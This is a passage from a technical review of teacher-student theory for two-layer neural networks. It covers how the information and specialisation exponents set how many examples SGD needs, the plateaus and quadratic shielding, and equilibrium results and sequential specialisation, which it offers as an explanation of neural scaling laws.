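Their estimate extends an earlier result for K = M = 1. It uses the information exponent ℓ, which Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath introduced in 2021. This is the lowest degree among the non-constant terms in the activation function's Hermite expansion. It is 1 for erf and ReLU, 2 for x² and 3 for x³ − 3x.

The exponent matters because the average pull towards the teacher vector is proportional to R^(ℓ−1) when R is small. For ℓ = 1 the pull is present even at R = 0. For higher ℓ it vanishes at R = 0, and a student with random weights starts with an overlap of only about 1/√N.

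For ℓ of three or more, a rough estimate is that the student needs about N^(ℓ−1) examples. Each example raises R by about (η/N)R^(ℓ−1) on average, so R needs about N^(ℓ/2)/η examples to leave its starting range. Over t examples, the random parts of the corrections add up to about η√t/N, and they will swamp the initial overlap unless this sum stays below about 1/√N. So η can be at most about N^(1−ℓ/2), and putting the largest such η into N^(ℓ/2)/η gives N^(ℓ−1).

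According to Zhou and colleagues, the theorem gives the same power of N, with the student needing N^(ℓ−1) examples for ℓ ≥ 2 and N for ℓ = 1, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that each example is used only once, and a student that reuses examples can sometimes need fewer.

In a network with many hidden units, a low information exponent does not imply fast specialisation. The linear component of erf pulls every student unit from the start, but towards the sum of the teacher vectors rather than towards individual ones.

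### Following the distribution of the overlaps

Zhou and colleagues give the teacher random Gaussian weights and make the student equally wide (K = M). They divide both outputs by √K, which makes their learning rate η equivalent to 2η/K in the 1995 update rule. After each step they rescale all the student's weights by a common factor to keep the average squared length of its weight vectors at one.

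Instead of individual overlaps they use moments such as

m_ℓ(R) = (1/K) Σ_in R_in^ℓ,

and likewise m_ℓ(Q) and m_ℓ(T). If all the vectors have length one, the generalisation error is

ε_g = ½ Σ_ℓ c_ℓ² [ m_ℓ(T) − 2m_ℓ(R) + m_ℓ(Q) ],

where c_ℓ² is again the variance that the component of degree ℓ contributes to a hidden unit's output. Each degree has its own term in the error, and the student reduces these terms at very different speeds.

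The linear term depends only on the difference between the sum of the student vectors and the sum of the teacher vectors. On average, this difference shrinks by a factor of e every N/(2ηc_1²) examples. For ReLU, that is every 2N/η examples, or 20,000 examples when N = 1,000 inputs and η = 0.1.

The quadratic term measures how far the matrix Σ_i J_i J_iᵀ is from Σ_n B_n B_nᵀ. Matching the two takes on the order of KN/η examples, because there are far more numbers to match. For ReLU the characteristic time is (π/2)KN/η, or about 16 million examples when K = N = 1,000 and η = 0.1.

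Keeping only the largest terms in Saad and Solla's equations gives the equations for the linear stage. For the quadratic stage, Zhou and colleagues also assume that the overlaps are jointly Gaussian, so that their means and variances determine all the higher moments. Up to the plateau, the predicted error curves closely matched those of simulated ReLU, ELU and tanh networks with 400 hidden units and 100 inputs. (ELU passes positive activations unchanged and levels off smoothly at −1 for negative ones.) When the activation function had only a linear and a quadratic component, the equations described all of training, down to zero error.

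### A plateau without a common overlap

A student that has matched both components still has not identified any teacher unit. Its vectors can be any rotated version of the teacher's,

J_i = Σ_n O_in B_n,

where O is an orthogonal K × K matrix. In a wide network each student vector mixes nearly all the teacher vectors, and every overlap remains of order 1/√N.

All of the error then comes from the components above degree two. The student's components at these degrees are still uncorrelated with the teacher's, so both contribute, and the error is the sum of c_ℓ² over degrees ℓ ≥ 3. This is 0.011 for ReLU. For erf, which has no quadratic component, it is 1/3 − 1/π ≈ 0.015, which is also the plateau error of a wide student at equilibrium.

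The erf value is twice that of a narrow online student, because the rescaling keeps the vectors from shortening on the plateau. For ReLU the rescaling makes little difference, because matching the quadratic component already fixes the vectors' average squared length. For erf and tanh only the rescaling fixes this length, so the estimates for these functions may not apply to a student whose vectors can shorten.

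### How one overlap breaks away

The linear and quadratic components stop contributing to the student's average corrections once the student has matched them. The specialisation exponent r, as Zhou and colleagues call it, is the lowest degree of three or more in the activation function's expansion. It is 3 for erf, tanh and ELU, and 4 for ReLU.

In narrow networks, the average ⟨g′(x_i) g′(y_n)⟩ drives specialisation. The component of degree r contributes r c_r² R_in^(r−1) to this average, so if t counts examples, a single overlap R grows as

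dR/dt ≈ (2ηr c_r²/(KN)) R^(r−1).

On the plateau of a narrow network, all the overlaps share a common value R*, whose size sets the rate at which small differences grow. In a wide network, this common value is of order 1/K, while the random overlaps are much larger, of order 1/√K. The growth of each random overlap therefore depends on its own size and is not exponential.

The largest overlap of each student unit therefore has a head start. Among K Gaussian numbers, the largest is typically about √(2 ln K) standard deviations above zero, which puts the starting value R_0 at order √(log K/K). Integrating the growth law from there gives

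t ≈ KN / (2r(r − 2) η c_r² R_0^(r−2)),

which is of order K^(1+r/2)/(log K)^((r−2)/2) at a fixed learning rate. The student spends most of this time near the start. For r = 3, the overlap takes half of it just to double, and for r = 4 three-quarters.

For erf, the narrow-network estimate of NK² ln N examples holds only when N is much larger than K². Extending it to K = N would give K³ ln K, which is larger than the wide-network estimate. At the boundary, where K is about √N, both estimates give about N² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the two theories are consistent.

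The growth law leaves out the noise in the corrections. Each noisy step lengthens the student's vectors in random directions, and the rescaling then shrinks every overlap by an amount proportional to η²R. Since R^(r−1) is much smaller than R at the start, this shrinkage exceeds the growth unless η is at most of order R_0^(r−2). At that learning rate, specialisation takes K^r/(log K)^(r−2) examples.

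| | r = 3 (erf, tanh, ELU) | r = 4 (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed learning rate, noise neglected | K^2.5/√(log K) | K³/log K |
| Learning rate lowered to control the noise | K³/log K | K⁴/(log K)² |

A single student unit with information exponent r needs only N^(r−1) examples. Zhou and colleagues attribute the additional factor of K to the width. A student unit has to find one of the K teacher units from their combined output, to which each contributes only a small part, and its own contribution to the student's output is equally small.

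### Noise that training undoes

Zhou and colleagues measured when specialisation begins in networks with K = N, the largest with 560 hidden units. Their activation functions had a linear component, a quadratic component and one higher component of degree 3, 4, 5 or 6, and they kept η at 0.1. The onset times followed the formula for a fixed learning rate, even though the formula neglects noise.

This was better than the noise estimate allows. For r = 4 and K = 560, balancing growth against shrinkage gives a maximum usable learning rate of roughly 0.04, so noise should have limited the largest networks.

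Zhou and colleagues propose an explanation they call quadratic shielding. A correction is the product of the output error, the slope g′(x_i) and the input. The linear and quadratic components no longer contribute to the output error, but they still make up most of the slope, so they turn the remaining error into large random corrections.

The linear component, for example, adds the same random vector to every student unit. This changes the sum of the student vectors, and training corrects the change over about the next N/η examples. Training corrects disturbances of the quadratic component in the same way, over about KN/η examples. Both corrections take few examples compared with the length of the plateau, so only the noise from the component of degree r accumulates.

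By this argument, the usable learning rate rises by a factor of about ⟨g′²⟩/c_r², which is 75 for ReLU and about 28 for erf, where only the linear component provides shielding. If the student trains at the highest usable rate, the number of examples needed to specialise falls by the same factor but still scales with the same power of K.

To test the mechanism, Zhou and colleagues trained 16 copies of a student with K = N = 100 from the same starting weights but on different examples, and measured how fast their overlaps drifted apart. Over short periods the spread grew at a rate proportional to c_r². Over periods longer than the quadratic relaxation time, the rate was proportional to c_r⁴, as shielding predicts.

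### How firm the estimate is

If the weights always matched the teacher's linear and quadratic components perfectly, the noise from those components would cancel exactly on every example. The noise calculation assumes that ordinary training keeps the weights close enough to this state, and the experiment with 16 copies supports this assumption.

For the growth law, Zhou and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the other overlaps do not on average cancel the growth of R. Near the start, the combined effect of these overlaps on R can be as large as the R^(r−1) term, so they could in principle cancel the growth. Zhou and colleagues checked the assumption numerically by comparing the actual growth of the largest overlaps with R^(r−1) at several network sizes. They also assume that the moments are self-averaging, which the existing theorems establish only for networks with few hidden units.

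The simulations support the K^(1+r/2) law for a fixed learning rate. They do not test the K^r law, which applies when noise limits the learning rate. With shielding, noise may limit the learning rate only in very wide networks. For the degree-4 activation function in the experiments, a rough estimate suggests that noise would begin to matter at η = 0.1 when K reaches tens of thousands.

The theory predicts when specialisation begins but does not give a small set of equations for the transition itself. If each student vector starts partly aligned with its own teacher vector, five quantities describe the rest of training well, but such a student skips the transition because it is already specialised.

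### Three patterns of specialisation

The activation function also affects how the units specialise. Zhou and colleagues compared ReLU, tanh and ELU in networks with 50 inputs and 200 hidden units.

The nonlinear part of ReLU does not depend on the sign of the activation, so a student unit turns towards B_n or −B_n depending on the sign of its initial overlap. The overlaps split into a group near 1 and a group near −1, and any proportion of the two is stationary in the equations for the matched overlaps. The units that turn towards −B_n keep the student from learning the teacher perfectly, as Safran and Shamir found in much smaller networks.

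With tanh, some pairs of student units point in opposite directions during the transition. Because tanh is odd, their outputs cancel, which can temporarily lower the error. This cancellation may substitute for shortening the weight vectors, which the rescaling prevents. The pairs later separate, and every student unit aligns with its teacher unit.

Neither complication occurs with ELU, because it has both odd and even components above degree one. Its cubic component distinguishes B_n from −B_n, and its even components keep opposite student units from cancelling.

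Several student units may at first align with the same teacher unit, and the one-to-one matching emerges later. An overlap needs only about K²/η examples to grow from one fixed value to another, such as from 0.2 to 0.6, so the plateau accounts for most of the training time.

### How much the examples could reveal

An online student trains on far more examples than it has weights. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) calculated how many examples an ideal student would need to specialise. This student knows the teacher's architecture and the distribution of its weights. It stores P examples, with P proportional to N², and averages over all possible weights according to their probability given those examples. As in the online theory, K is proportional to N.

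They found two phases. When P/N² is small, the ideal student learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher. Its error depends on the distribution of the teacher's first-layer weights only through its mean and variance, so weights of ±1 give the same error as Gaussian ones. Above a critical value of P/N², student units begin to align with individual teacher units. For tanh, which has no quadratic component, the error stays flat after the student learns the linear component until it specialises.

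Hidden units specialise together if their output weights are all equal. If the weights take several values, the units with the largest weights specialise first. Barbier and colleagues illustrated this with four equally common output weights, ±1.34 and ±0.45, the activation function tanh(2x) and K = N/2. The units with weights ±1.34 specialised first, and the others followed at P/N² ≈ 5. The second transition reduced the error much less than the first. Gaussian output weights produce a continuous series of such transitions.

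They then tested whether algorithms can find the specialised state. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weights according to their probability, followed the predicted specialised solution when it started close to the teacher. From random weights, it quickly reached the error of the quadratic approximation and stalled there. With equal output weights or the four values above, the escape time grew exponentially with N. ADAM, a widely used optimiser, did not always specialise, and when it did, it also took exponentially long. A faster method based on message passing and matrix spectra stayed at the error of the quadratic approximation for every P/N². For Gaussian output weights, the tests did not settle whether specialisation is hard.

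These results are compatible with online learning needing a polynomial number of examples. When K = N, an online tanh student that needs K³ examples uses about N times as many as the ideal student stores. A few examples per weight contain enough information to identify the teacher's units, but the algorithms tested could not extract it in a reasonable time.

The equilibrium theory uses the replica method and assumes that the outputs of the teacher and student are jointly Gaussian. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the theory is exact for a single hidden layer if the activation function has no quadratic component, and they prove part of the conjecture for a special case. With a quadratic component, one step of the calculation may be only approximate.

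They checked that case against a rigorous result for units that square their activation. Such units cannot specialise when the teacher's weights are Gaussian, yet for K below about N the equations seemed to favour a specialised solution. The predicted free energy was within about 1 per cent of the correct value, and numerical error may explain the discrepancy.

### Teachers whose units differ in strength

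Unequal output weights also provably produce a sequence of transitions in online learning. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) consider a teacher with M perpendicular vectors of length one, where M grows no faster than a small power of N. The teacher's activation function is even, and its lowest-degree component has degree r of at least 4. The student units therefore have no linear or quadratic component to learn first, which would have pulled them all in a common way.

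Each student unit's output weight equals the squared length of its vector, so training changes both at once. The vectors start extremely short. Ren and colleagues proved that a student unit with starting cosine R_0 learns a teacher unit with output weight v at a sharply defined time proportional to

1/(η v R_0^(r−2)).

The dependence on R_0 is the same as in Zhou and colleagues' estimate. Until shortly before this time, the unit has barely turned towards the teacher vector and its output is negligible. Shortly afterwards, it matches the teacher's direction and output weight.

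For r = 4, the teacher-student pair of units with the largest product of teacher output weight and squared starting cosine matches first. The next pair to match is the one with the largest product among the remaining units. Training excludes matched units automatically, because a teacher unit that the student has reproduced no longer contributes to the error and stops attracting other student units. To learn M teacher units, the student needs only about M log M units of its own.

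The total number of examples is N^(r−1) times a power of M, divided by the square of the smallest output weight. The informal statement of the theorem mistakenly multiplies by this square instead of dividing by it. Earlier results for comparable training methods required a number of examples that grew exponentially with the ratio of the largest output weight to the smallest.

### From separate steps to a power law

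When many units specialise one after another, the sum of their separate drops in error can form a smooth curve. Suppose the n-th teacher unit has an output weight proportional to n^(−b), with b above ½, and ignore the random differences in starting cosines. The student learns unit n after a time proportional to n^b. The units it has not yet learned contribute

Σ_{m>n} m^(−2b) ≈ n^(1−2b)/(2b − 1)

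to the error. Since n grows as t^(1/b), the error falls as t^(−(2b−1)/b). For b = 1 this is 1/t, so a tenfold reduction in error takes ten times as many steps. A student with K hidden units can learn only about K teacher units, which leaves a final error of order K^(1−2b), up to logarithms.

This calculation holds the learning rate fixed, but weaker units also require a smaller learning rate. With the best learning rate for a given number of examples, the error falls only half as fast on a logarithmic scale, so for b = 1 it is proportional to the inverse square root of the number of examples.

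Ren and colleagues compared the fixed-rate prediction with gradient descent on the average error for 2,048 inputs, 1,024 teacher units and b = 0.8. The theory predicts that, with the best student width for each amount of computation, the error falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of computation. The measured error fell slightly faster, which they attribute to the finite number of teacher units.

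The quadratic case needs a different proof because the student units do not learn independently. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, studied it for a teacher whose width grows more slowly than N. Rotating the student's vectors does not change its output, so they measured how much of each teacher vector lies in the span of the student vectors. This span comes to include the teacher vectors one at a time, again in order of their output weights, and the error falls with the same power of time as in Ren's calculation.

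Specialisation needs far fewer examples here than for higher-degree functions. For b above ½, about N are enough, up to logarithmic factors, because a few strong units account for most of the output. For b below ½, the theorem requires about NM^(1+b). With equal output weights (b = 0), this is NM, the number of weights in the teacher, which is close to the smallest number possible. The proof keeps the student vectors perpendicular and of length one during training, but simulations of ordinary online gradient descent with 3,200 inputs, 2,400 teacher units and b = 1 also produced a power law.

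A student that has found the right space has not yet specialised. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues add a separate fitting step that rotates and rescales the student's vectors to match individual teacher vectors. This match is possible only because the output weights differ, which makes the teacher vectors the unique eigenvectors of a matrix determined by the examples. The error is no lower for this rotation than for others.

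Both papers offer these results as a possible explanation of neural scaling laws, the power laws by which the error of large language models falls with more data and larger models. The power law that Worschech and Rosenow found for correlated inputs appears after the student has specialised, whereas in these two papers the error falls because the student specialises to one teacher unit after another.
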